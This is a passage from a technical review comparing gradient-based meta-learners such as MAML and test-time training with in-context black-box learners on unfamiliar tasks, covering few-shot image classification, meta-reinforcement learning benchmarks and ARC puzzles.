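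Training on many tasks is not enough for every black-box learner. The LSTM in the table trained on about 34 million tasks but scored only 28.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the amount of memory available for the current task predicted performance better than the number of parameters. For 100 examples, the transformer at its default size stores about 100,000 numbers as attention keys and another 100,000 as values, while the LSTM's hidden state had 256. This matches Kirsch and Schmidhuber's earlier criticism that recurrent networks have too little memory for what they learn about a new task.

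### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the difference comes from how broadly the black-box learners were trained. SNAIL was trained on one family of sine curves, so a rule that worked only for that family was enough to do well in training. For GPICL, memorizing what a particular digit looked like was almost useless, because the training tasks scrambled the digits in millions of different ways.

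The studies also tested different kinds of shift. Kirsch and colleagues scrambled the test images in the same way as the training images and rescaled every dataset to the same average and spread. The transformer therefore received a picture of a shoe as a list of numbers roughly the same size as those in training, with one of the same ten labels. Nothing in the test corresponds to doubling an amplitude, so GPICL's success on clothing does not show that it could have handled Finn and Levine's larger sine curves.

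The number of examples matters too. Finn and Levine's learners had five points on a curve, or one drawing of each character, whereas GPICL had about ten images of each class. With more examples, a learner gains more from using them efficiently, and a transformer can compare the new image with all 99 examples at once.

The gradient-based learners in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment had no such access to earlier examples. They processed the images one at a time and took a single gradient step on each. Finn and Levine's MAML took every step on all of a task's examples and could reuse them any number of times. Its main advantage on unfamiliar curves came from extra steps, which the online version did not take. Repeated passes over the 99 images might well have raised the scores of both SGD and MAML.

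MAML also seems to have used a very simple network, since the best SGD baseline had no hidden layers and Kirsch and colleagues describe MAML as the same method with a learned starting point. Without hidden layers, each weight applies directly to one scrambled pixel. A new random matrix changes what that pixel means, so the old weight is as likely to hurt as to help. Kirsch and colleagues give a related explanation, that MAML works mainly by reusing features, which is less useful across such varied tasks. The theorem that one gradient step can represent any learner would not apply to such a network, because it requires a deep one.

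The 2022 experiment shows that a transformer can learn unfamiliar datasets without gradient steps if its training is broad enough. It leaves open whether a deeper MAML network, taking repeated gradient steps on the same examples, would have matched the transformer.

### Plain fine-tuning can beat MAML

Gradient descent on a new task does not require meta-learning. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 everyday classes. They then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced and trained for 100 steps on the new task. In their test, this task had five images each of five bird species from CUB, a dataset of 200 species.

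| Method | What it does with the new examples | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a new last layer | 65.6% |
| ProtoNet | Compares a new image with each class's average | 62.0% |
| RelationNet | Compares images using a learned network | 57.7% |
| MatchingNet | Compares a new image with each example | 53.1% |
| MAML | Takes a few gradient steps | 51.3% |

Fine-tuning performed best and MAML worst, though both use gradient descent on the new task. This result is evidence against what MAML's outer loop learned, not against gradient steps in general. ProtoNet, RelationNet and MatchingNet also beat MAML without changing any weights at test time. They are not pure black boxes, because their designers chose to have them classify images by comparison, but their results show that a gradient step does not guarantee better performance on distant tasks.

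MAML did much better when the training and test tasks were more similar. With a smaller network trained on other bird species, it scored 75.8 per cent on new species, compared with 64.2 per cent for fine-tuning.

MAML did poorly on the out-of-distribution bird images partly because it took too few adaptation steps. When Chen and colleagues gave it 100 steps, as many as fine-tuning had used, its accuracy improved significantly. They concluded that the meta-learners had done worse because they adapted too little. This agrees with Finn and Levine's finding that extra steps help most on unfamiliar tasks. Comparisons that give MAML only its usual few steps can therefore understate the benefit of explicit gradient steps.

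Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, examine MAML's starting weights as a possible further cause. These weights need to work well only after the gradient steps.

They illustrate this with two tasks and a single parameter x. The first task has its lowest loss at x = 5 and the second at x = 100, but below x = 50 the second task's loss slopes so gently that gradient descent makes little progress. Ordinary training settles near 5 and never solves the second task. With 25 steps per task, MAML starts at about 85, from where gradient descent can reach either minimum. Before any steps, the combined loss at 85 is about 8,500, compared with about 2,700 near 5, because MAML chooses the starting point for its loss after the 25 steps on these two tasks. On an unfamiliar task, gradient descent from that point may not reach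 a useful solution.

MAML also specializes to the amount of data in its training tasks. When Huisman and colleagues trained it with more examples per class, it did worse on tasks that had only one.

To see whether fine-tuning learns broader features, Huisman and colleagues froze each trained network and trained a new last layer to distinguish all the test classes at once. The fine-tuning networks did best in every setting, while MAML's features became less useful as its networks got deeper. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can use varied features when a task is unfamiliar, whereas MAML has kept only those that suited its training tasks.

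Their correlations only partly support this. Among fine-tuning networks trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on birds, those with broader features learned better from one example per class (a correlation of 0.71). For MAML the correlation was −0.85, so networks with narrower features did better on the birds. These figures mix networks of three depths, and depth could account for much of the pattern. When the network had only four layers, MAML was the most accurate method in every setting, including tests on a different dataset. Its weakness on distant tasks therefore depends on network size as well as distance.

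### Rankings that change with the test

A method's rank on one shift may not carry over to another. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, compared four meta-learners on several benchmarks, including Zappos, a set of shoe photographs in which each task is to recognize shoes with a particular pair of attributes. They tested the learners on attribute pairs drawn the same way as in training and on attributes that never appeared in training. They also used mini-ImageNet, where the test classes are always new. In the table, ridge regression and SVM are standard classifiers that the learner fits to the features of the new examples.

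| Learner | Zappos, same distribution | Zappos, new attributes | mini-ImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

The top three methods reverse their order between the first column and the last. Task unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the reversal, because the middle column also tests unfamiliar tasks and has the same order as the first. MAML came last in all three columns, though on mini-ImageNet it was only 0.2 points behind ProtoNet.

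Setlur and colleagues also tested two methods that, like Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning, are based on ordinary supervised training. Both beat all four meta-learners on new classes, but neither beat the best meta-learner on new images of the training classes. Meta-learning seems to have improved accuracy on familiar tasks while reducing it somewhat on unfamiliar ones.

Small differences on these benchmarks can also mislead. Mini-ImageNet has only 20 test classes. Setlur and colleagues took two learners whose true accuracies, measured over 120 classes, differed by half a point, and compared them repeatedly on 20 randomly chosen classes. The worse learner scored higher in 15 per cent of these comparisons. Deciding when to stop training adds more uncertainty. On one benchmark, the version that did best on separate validation classes scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the best version available.

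The 14-point gap between fine-tuning and MAML on birds is far too large for this kind of noise to explain. But Setlur and colleagues did not test a recurrent network or transformer that reads the examples as a sequence, so we cannot use their results to rank the two designs. The results do suggest caution about generalizing from sine curves or scrambled clothing to other shifts.

### Better features and broader training

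It remains unclear whether gradient-based or black-box learners do better, and the difference may matter less than the features a learner starts with. Kirsch and colleagues repeated their experiment after passing every image through a network trained on ImageNet. They still meta-trained GPICL only on digits, but its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from about 19 to about 45 per cent. That gain is much larger than any difference they found between the learners on CIFAR10.

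Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, combined ready-made features of this kind with broader training. Their transformer, GEOM, learns in context from the output of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets from ten domains such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, holding out one domain at a time for testing. Accuracy on the held-out domain rose as they increased the training datasets from 9 to 18 to 27. The gains were small in domains such as microscopy and manufacturing, where the researchers think simple visual details matter most.

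They then tried to separate the variety of classes from the number of images, using datasets outside the collection. Adding classes, with the same number of images in each, raised GEOM's accuracy on CUB's birds from 62.2 to 88.9 per cent. Then adding more images per class raised it only to 90.4. On satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 63.7 to 78.4 with the first change and to 79.3 with the second. The first change also increased the total number of images, so it does not fully isolate variety, but the pattern is consistent with GPICL's need for many different tasks.

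These scores cannot be compared with the 51.3 per cent that MAML reached on birds in 2019, because GEOM had a larger feature network and far more varied training data. Even with the largest training set, GEOM scored only 31.7 per cent on photographs of skin lesions, where guessing among five classes would give 20 per cent.

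## Evidence from reinforcement learning

In the few-shot experiments, researchers chose each learner's examples, but a reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own. This could undermine the case for consistency, because a guarantee about learning from unlimited data helps little if the agent keeps collecting the wrong data.

Xiong and colleagues trained MAML, RL² and VariBAD on one set of goals and tested them on goals from another set. They then compared each learner with an agent trained from scratch on the new goal.

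### The consistency score

Their main measure is the consistency score:

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

Each R is a return, the total reward from an episode. R_untrained is the return of a network with random weights, and R_scratch is that network's return after ordinary training on the test task. R_adapted is the meta-trained agent's return after it adapts to that task.

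In the simplest task, the agent starts at the center of a circle of radius 1 and has 100 steps to find a hidden goal on the edge. The reward at each step is minus the agent's distance to the goal, so standing still would give a return of −100. Suppose an untrained agent also gets −100, an agent trained from scratch gets −20, and a meta-trained agent gets −36 after adapting. The meta-trained agent has improved on the untrained agent by 64, compared with 80 for the agent trained from scratch, so its score is 64/80, or 0.80.

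A score of 1 therefore means the agent performed as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means it did no better than one with random weights. Scores can also be negative. In this example, a score of −0.49 corresponds to a return of about −139, which an agent could get by walking straight to the wrong side of the circle.

### MAML, RL² and VariBAD on unfamiliar goals

For the navigation task, Xiong and colleagues divided the edge of the circle into four parts, trained on goals in one part and tested on goals in another. A sparse-reward version rewarded the agent only when it came close to the goal. For Cheetah, the simulated running robot, they used six ranges of target speed between −3 and 3, where negative speeds mean running backwards. They also transferred agents from matching a target speed to running as far as possible in one direction, and between Cheetah and Ant, a robot with a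 different body.

Xiong and colleagues tested two versions each of RL² and VariBAD, the usual one with fixed weights and one that kept training all its parts by gradient descent on the new task. The table gives average scores over all pairs in which the training and test sets differ.

| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Between Cheetah and Ant |
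|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The theory predicted the results well on tasks other than sparse navigation. On those tasks, MAML performed nearly as well as training from scratch, while RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights often did no better than an untrained network.

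The results are stronger evidence for gradient steps at test time than for MAML. VariBAD was not meta-trained for gradient descent on a new task, yet with gradient updates it matched or beat MAML everywhere except between Cheetah and Ant. Plain fine-tuning also did better than MAML in the bird experiment. RL² gained less from gradient updates than VariBAD did. Xiong and colleagues suggest that VariBAD may adapt better because it separates working out the task from choosing actions.

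Each score compares a learner with a version of itself trained from scratch, so two learners with a score of 0.99 may earn quite different returns. The results come from only three training runs per experiment.

### Final performance and speed

The learners in the table had very different amounts of data for adaptation. The gradient-updated learners had 2 million frames (time steps) on navigation and Cheetah speed, equal to 20,000 episodes of navigation or 10,000 of Cheetah. They had 5 million frames for sparse navigation and 10 million for transfer between Cheetah and Ant. The fixed-weight learners adapted over a few episodes, as their designers intended. The earlier comparison of MetaGenRL with RL² had the same imbalance.

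The table therefore compares where the learners finish. It can't tell us which would do best after five episodes.

Training from scratch scores 1 by definition, so a high score alone does not show that meta-learning helps. MAML's 0.99 on Cheetah means its earlier training did not stop it from reaching a good final result. To be useful here, meta-learning must also reach that result faster than training from scratch.

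Xiong and colleagues compared meta-trained agents with training from scratch using a consistency rate, which is the number of frames that training from scratch needs to reach its peak divided by the number that the meta-trained agent needs. A rate above 1 means that the meta-trained agent learned faster. On ordinary navigation, RL² and VariBAD with gradient updates were slower than training from scratch on most unfamiliar goals. MAML was faster on some and slower on others.

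On Cheetah, adaptation was generally faster than training from scratch when the new target speed was closer to the training speed than to zero. For instance, an agent trained at speeds of 2 to 3 should save time by adapting when it has to run at 1 to 2, while one trained at 0 to 1 should lose time by adapting when it has to run backwards at the same speeds.

This rate means little without the consistency score. For example, MAML had very high rates on sparse navigation because it reached its highest return almost immediately, and that return was no better than an untrained agent's.

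### When the agent never finds a reward

MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation follows from how REINFORCE estimates the gradient in its inner loop. The estimate adds up terms of the form

G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the agent takes action a_t in state s_t, and G_t is the reward that follows. If an agent never gets close enough to the goal to receive a reward, every G_t is zero and so is the whole sum. No step size can help, because there is nothing to multiply.

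Xiong and colleagues found that MAML's gradients stayed at exactly zero throughout adaptation. The agent kept exploring a small area in the direction of its training goals, so it collected more data but none of it was useful.

A larger budget may not solve this. Five million frames amount to 50,000 episodes of navigation. If an agent has a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching the goal area in each episode, its chance of reaching it at least once is about 0.5 per cent. Meta-training can therefore make a task harder than it would be for an untrained agent, which has no learned preference for the wrong direction.

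VariBAD was trained on goals to the left, and when its weights were fixed, it also followed the same path to the left in every episode. Once gradient updates began, its path started to vary and sometimes went right.

Xiong and colleagues trace this to two parts of VariBAD that keep learning while every return is zero. One predicts what will happen next, and the other, the critic, estimates future reward. As these parts change, they disturb the agent's behavior enough to make it explore. This exploration is largely accidental, which may explain why VariBAD still scored only 0.29.

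*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that learning without reward can help. The agent's memory is a small neural network. At every time step, a gradient update trains it to predict one transformed version of the agent's latest input from another. The loss doesn't require reward, so the memory keeps learning while the agent searches. The memory resets at the start of each episode, but the agent keeps a summary of every earlier episode.

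They compared METTA with two transformer agents, TrMRL and ECET, in a small maze that gave a reward only at the goal.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps until success or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

TrMRL's overlap of 1.00 means it covered the same ground in every episode. When Najar and colleagues turned off METTA's memory updates but kept its summaries, its success rate in the maze dropped sharply.

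The maze is better evidence about sparse rewards than about extrapolation, because the test tasks differed from the training tasks only in where the agent and the goal started. It is also a poor setting for transformers, which need a lot of computation to process long histories.

### When adaptation makes an agent worse

A gradient step can harm even an agent that receives plenty of reward. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, measured MAML's returns before and after its single gradient step, using about 20 episodes of data per task. The step usually helped, but it significantly lowered returns for target speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 on Cheetah and 0.6 to 1.6 on Ant. Some of these speeds were within the agents' training range.

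At these speeds, the starting policy already earned its highest returns. The outer loop optimizes only average performance after the step, so training does not specifically preserve performance on tasks the agent could already do. Noise may make this worse. Near the best policy for a task, the true gradient is close to zero, so an estimate from 20 episodes may be mostly noise, and almost any change to the policy will lower returns.

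Returns fell as the target speed moved further outside the training range, but the benefit of the gradient step there stayed roughly constant. The step therefore hurt performance mainly on tasks where the agent needed little adaptation. This weakens the claim that a MAML step always improves performance, but it doesn't suggest that the step fails on unfamiliar tasks in particular.

Deleu and Bengio tried to prevent the harm by requiring the step to improve returns with high probability on most tasks. In their early experiments, this requirement did not significantly reduce the harm. In a simulation, the designer can test the policies from before and after the step and keep the better one, but on a physical robot the test may cause damage.

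VariBAD had a milder version of the same problem. When Xiong and colleagues applied gradient updates to it on familiar tasks, it sometimes performed worse than the fixed-weight version, especially with sparse rewards. An agent that can switch gradient updates on and off would ideally detect whether its current task is unfamiliar.

### Evidence that memory-based agents extrapolate better

Hoppmann and Scholz reach the opposite conclusion from Xiong and colleagues. Their survey traces the research that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer-based agent that learns new tasks in context. They report that memory-based agents, their term for black-box learners, did much better than MAML on unfamiliar tasks.

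Their evidence comes from one experiment in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022), which introduced TrMRL. Melo trained several agents on Cheetah with target speeds from 0 to 3, then tested them on 20 tasks with speeds from 3 to 4. TrMRL's weights were fixed during testing, and the agents had only a few episodes to adapt. The results are averages over three training runs.

From Melo's graphs, Hoppmann and Scholz estimated returns on unfamiliar speeds of about −100 for TrMRL, about −150 for RL², and between −100 and −300 for VariBAD. They give MAML's return as −500 in one passage and −400 in another. MAML was already behind on familiar speeds, with about −150 compared with −25 for the other three, so much of its deficit isn't due to extrapolation. Hoppmann and Scholz acknowledge that they can't tell from the published graphs why RL² did so well.

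It is also unclear whether TrMRL learned to run at the new speeds. If each episode lasts 200 steps, as in Xiong and colleagues' Cheetah tasks, and the penalty at each step is the difference between the actual and target speeds, an agent that always ran at 3, the top of its training range, would get a return of about −100, because the average target was about 3.5. TrMRL could have earned its score by staying within its training range, like the posterior mean learner, which never predicts a slope above 5.

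Under the same assumptions, MAML's returns correspond to running at a speed of about 1 to 1.5, near the middle of the training range. This result resembles the slope example after a single gradient step. MAML may have failed here because it had too little time to adapt.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Melo tested a modest increase in speed and allowed a few episodes for adaptation. Xiong and colleagues included much larger changes, such as running in the opposite direction, and allowed 10,000 episodes. They also found that RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights could partly cope with small changes in speed.

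### Robot-arm tasks and recent agents

More recent comparisons mostly use Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its ML10 benchmark, an agent trains on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door, and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 kinds and is tested on the other five. It is harder to measure how far these test tasks are from the training tasks than it is for a higher running speed, but they are closer to what people usually mean by a new task.

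In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran MAML and RL² on these benchmarks with Meta-World's newer reward functions, and the two did about equally well. They gave each agent ten episodes to adapt and repeated training ten times, so this is a fairer test than most. They also found that earlier papers had used two different sets of reward functions without making this clear, so many published scores can't be compared.

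Meta-learners that perform equally on new tasks can still perform poorly. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that MAML succeeded 13.2 per cent of the time on the five new tasks. It succeeded 42 per cent of the time at closing a door, after training to open one, but never at pulling a lever or placing an object on a shelf. Performance on new tasks improved early in training, before the agent began to specialize in its training tasks.

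MAML compared well with transformers in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025). The study ranked seven methods on each new task throughout training, with 1 as the best rank. The table leaves out the study's own method, whose rank averaged 2.50 on ML10 and 2.32 on ML45.

| Method | Design | Average rank, ML10 | Average rank, ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Gradient-based | 2.25 | 2.48 |
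| ECET | Transformer | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | Recurrent network | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | Transformer | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | Transformer | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | Task inference | 3.94 | 3.83 |

These ranks are weak evidence that MAML's gradient step helps. You and Kurniawati describe their tests as zero-shot, with no adaptation before evaluation and no gradient updates during it. If this also applied to MAML, its inner loop never ran, and its ranks reflect only its starting weights. They also took the transformer results from an earlier paper instead of running those agents. On some tasks, nearly every method had the same rank, probably because none of them succeeded.

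In Najar and colleagues' experiments, METTA did much better than the other agents, which included MAML, RL² and several transformers. It succeeded more than half the time on the new tasks in ML10 and ML45, leading the others by up to about 40 percentage points. METTA's memory learns by gradient descent, but turning the updates off made little difference on ML10, so its lead there is not clear evidence for explicit gradient steps.

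The updates mattered more on a pushing task where the agent couldn't see the goal and had to find it by trial and error. Without them, METTA started much lower and had not caught up after 25 episodes. In ML10, the agent can see the goal's coordinates and mainly has to recognize what kind of task it faces. Gradient updates therefore seem to help most when the agent has to discover something during the episode.

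Black-box agents may also be capable of better performance than these comparisons suggest. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early work showed only limited extrapolation and that the first strong results came in a 2023 paper by Laskin and colleagues. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) finds that agents that infer a task description often struggle with unfamiliar tasks, but that training on additional virtual tasks significantly improves their performance.

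*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a language model to learn from its earlier attempts across several episodes. In environments that were not part of this training, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did better than models fine-tuned with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, a language model's pretraining text already covers a vast range of situations, so it is hard to say how unfamiliar these environments were.

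### How data and rewards change the comparison

A black-box inner loop is a good choice when an agent has only a few episodes and its task is close to those it trained on. TrMRL, for example, reached its best performance on familiar Cheetah tasks in about 20 time steps, whereas MAML must collect whole episodes before its first update. When the task is far from training, rewards are frequent, and the agent has thousands of episodes to practice, Xiong and colleagues' results clearly favor gradient updates.

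Which agent is better also depends on how long it will be used. Suppose a black-box agent loses 150 units of reward in every episode of a new task and never improves. A gradient-based agent loses 500 at first but improves steadily, until after 10,000 episodes it loses only 50. By then it has lost 1.25 million more than the black-box agent, and at that rate it needs another 12,500 episodes to make up the difference.

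An agent may also face many new tasks instead of one, as when a delivery robot moves to a new country and has to learn many cities. To study this case, Xiong and colleagues continued the outer loop on tasks from the new distribution for 5 to 20 million frames, then tested each learner on further tasks from that distribution. A score of 1 now means that the agent did as well as one meta-trained entirely on the new distribution.

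| Learner after further meta-training | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Between Cheetah and Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| RL² | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| VariBAD | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.66 |

VariBAD beat MAML in every column, and RL² beat it in all but the last. A learner with no gradient step in its inner loop can therefore recover from a change in its tasks if there is enough data to repeat the outer loop. This still requires gradient descent, but only one run for the whole set of new tasks, after which the learner can learn each one within a few episodes.

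Sparse rewards affect the comparison between gradient-based and black-box meta-learners more than budget size does. MAML failed on sparse navigation even after 20 million frames of further meta-training, while RL² and VariBAD recovered most of the lost performance. In such tasks, designers should probably consider how the agent explores before considering which kind of inner loop to use.

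## Adding gradient steps to a learned learner

A designer can combine a learned inner loop with gradient descent. The black-box learner can first produce an answer from what it learned in training, and gradient steps on the new task's data can then correct that answer. RL² and VariBAD performed much better on unfamiliar goals when Xiong and colleagues used gradient descent to update the models' weights on the new task.

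Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, work out how much such steps can add. They measure how many bits a model saves in predicting new answers after it takes in a dataset, either through its context or through its weights. On average,

saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information the model keeps about the answers. Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels are possible. Decoding loss measures how far its predictions fall short of the best it could make from the information it kept. If all the data fit in the context, fine-tuning on the same data can beat in-context learning by at most the in-context decoding loss.

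In the slope example, a transformer that never predicts a slope above 5 still has all the examples from the line with slope 8 in its context. It uses this information badly, so gradient steps could help a lot. On a familiar task, the same transformer has little decoding loss, so gradient steps could help only a little and might make its predictions worse.

### MIER: correct the model, then the policy

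Mendonca and colleagues built MIER (model identification and experience relabeling) for unfamiliar reinforcement learning tasks. They wanted to reuse old data by estimating the value of each action, but each update to these estimates passes information about reward back by only one time step. With episodes of 200 steps, MAML's inner loop would need about 200 updates, and the outer loop would have to differentiate through all of them. Predicting what the environment will do next, by contrast, is ordinary supervised learning, so a few gradient steps can improve those predictions.

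On a new task, MIER works as follows:

1. The agent collects 200 or 400 time steps of experience, which is one or two episodes.
2. Gradient descent adjusts a context vector φ of five numbers, so that a neural network better predicts the next state s′ and reward r from the state s and action a. For 10 or 20 steps, it applies φ ← φ + α∇ log p(s′, r | s, a; θ, φ), while the network's weights θ stay fixed. In some environments, another 100 steps then update θ as well.
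3. The policy receives φ along with the current state and chooses actions. On familiar tasks, MIER can stop here.
4. MIER takes states from its stored training experience, chooses actions for them with the current policy, and predicts the next states and rewards with the adapted network. This is the relabeling.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the relabeled data. The last two steps then repeat.

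When only the reward changes between tasks, MIER keeps the old actions and next states and relabels just the reward. Suppose the Cheetah robot trained at target speeds up to 1.5 and must now run at 3. In an old record, it ran at 1.5 when the target was 1.5, so it received no penalty. With the new target, the adapted network should predict a penalty of 1.5 for the same movement. Training on many relabelled records pushes the policy towards running faster.

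The method would not be consistent if it stopped after the third step, because the policy has only received vectors for speeds up to 1.5 and may respond badly to even an accurate vector for a speed of 3. Training the policy removes this limit. The network predicts only one step ahead from a real state, so its errors don't build up over a long imaginary episode.

Mendonca and colleagues compared MIER with several other methods, including MAML, PEARL and MQL, which reuses old experience by reweighting it instead of relabeling it.

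| Robot | Training tasks | Test tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Speeds of 0 to 2.5 | Speeds of 2.5 to 3 | MIER level with MQL |
| Cheetah | Speeds of 0 to 1.5 | Speeds of 2.5 to 3 | MIER best |
| Ant | Directions in three quarters of a circle | Directions in the remaining quarter | MIER best by a wide margin |
| Cheetah | Controls reversed on three of the first five joints | Reversed on the sixth joint and two others | MIER best |
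| Ant | Controls reversed on four of the first seven joints | Reversed on the eighth joint and three others | MIER best |

Relabeling improved the results in both speed tests and both joint tests. Without it, MIER did no better than PEARL on Ant's reversed joints. Every method tested at varying distances from the training tasks got worse as the target speed or direction moved farther away, but MIER stayed ahead of MAML and PEARL.

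Some of MAML's deficit may come from too little training. Every method had the same amount of meta-training, 1.5 million time steps in most environments, and Mendonca and colleagues point out that MAML needs far more than methods that reuse old data. In the direction and joint tests, they updated only the five numbers of the context vector and left θ unchanged. MIER's success there shows that the trained network could already represent the new tasks, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can learn any new environment.

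### Test-time training on ARC puzzles

Language models can combine the two kinds of inner loop in a similar way. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to seven examples of a colored grid and its transformed version. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a partly correct answer.

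It is hard to get enough training data from so few examples. Akyürek and colleagues hold out one example at a time, put the others in the context, and train the model to predict the missing output, so four examples give four small in-context learning tasks. They create more tasks, up to 250 per puzzle, by rotating and reflecting the grids, swapping colors and reordering the examples. They then use gradient descent on these tasks to train a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle, which is a set of small matrices added to the model's weights.

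The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles in ARC's format. It solved 18.3 per cent of ARC's public evaluation puzzles with fixed weights and 47.1 per cent with test-time training. The higher score also depended on a voting procedure that combined answers to rotated and reflected versions of each puzzle, so the gradient steps may not account for the whole gain. The same combination of test-time training and voting reached 53.0 per cent with a stronger starting model, BARC, which had scored 39.3 per cent with its own form of test-time training.

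Akyürek and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 of the puzzles. The full method solved 29, about six times as many as the model with fixed weights. Compared with the full method, the version without the rotations and other transformations solved 16 fewer, and the version that trained on each grid and its answer separately, with no other examples in the context, solved 11 fewer.

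The second result recurred on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, with ten examples per task. Akyürek and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model without preliminary fine-tuning. In-context learning alone scored 50.5 per cent. Training on the examples separately scored 51.5 per cent, and training on held-out examples with the others in context scored 57.8 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from improving the model's in-context learning on each task, rather than replacing it with gradient descent.

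Results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 tasks and fell by at least that much on two others. Matching parentheses was among the most improved tasks, while accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that test-time training helps most with unfamiliar tasks that have a regular structure. They note that the model had probably seen Boolean expressions in pretraining, and that such problems need step-by-step calculation.

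It is unclear how unfamiliar the ARC puzzles were, because the model had practiced on thousands of similar ones and its original training data may have included the public puzzles. Combined with a program-writing system, their method scored 61.9 per cent on the public puzzles but 47.5 per cent on a hidden set, which they think may differ more from the training puzzles. Gradient steps are also not the only way to solve ARC puzzles. In their comparison, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 82.8 per cent.

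### When a gradient step beats more context

*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case simple enough to solve exactly. The model, as in Kwon and colleagues' work, is a single layer of linear attention that predicts with a learned matrix A. The layer receives n examples of a new linear task with d inputs. One gradient step then updates A, using k further examples as queries with known answers.

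Suppose first that the training tasks vary equally in every direction and the labels contain no noise. With a task vector of length 1, always predicting zero has an expected error of 1. The trained layer's error starts at about d/(n + d), and the step lowers it by about

k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³

The table applies their formulas to n = 200 and d = 400. The last column gives the error if the k examples are simply added to the context of a layer trained for the resulting length.

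| Extra examples k | Step from trained A | Step from A = 0 | Added to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

With many extra examples, starting the matrix A at zero works better than starting it at its trained value, because one gradient step can add only a rank-one matrix to A. If A starts at zero, this update is enough to store the new task's single vector, but it cannot undo a trained A that passes on noise in all 400 directions. Gozeten and colleagues found that further steps from the trained matrix had diminishing returns.

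On these familiar tasks, putting the extra examples in the context also works better than using them for a gradient step. Gozeten and colleagues compare the updated layer with one that never sees the k examples, which makes the step look better than it would if both layers had the same data.

The result changes if the new task lies in a direction that never varied in training. The trained A then ignores this direction, as in Kwon and colleagues' analysis of missing directions, and no number of examples in the context can bring the error below 1, but a gradient step can. With n = 250 and d = 500, the formulas give an error of 1.22 before the step, 0.81 after a step on 500 examples and 0.40 after a step on unlimited examples. Starting from zero instead of the trained A lowers the last two errors to 0.51 and 0.02. Test-time training therefore helps most when the fixed layer cannot use its context,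 but in such cases the trained starting point may be worse than zero.

GPT-2 behaved similarly in their experiments. They trained it on linear tasks with 60 inputs, then tested it on tasks that varied most in the directions that had varied least during training. The trained network did better when test-time training used few examples, but a network with random weights overtook it as the number rose from 64 towards 512.

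Gozeten and colleagues also applied test-time training to TabPFN, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table in context. With 200 rows in its context, the updated network performed almost as well as the original did with 1,000. But the update used 1,000 labelled rows, so it saves computation on later predictions without reducing the labelled data needed.

### When in-context learning generalizes better

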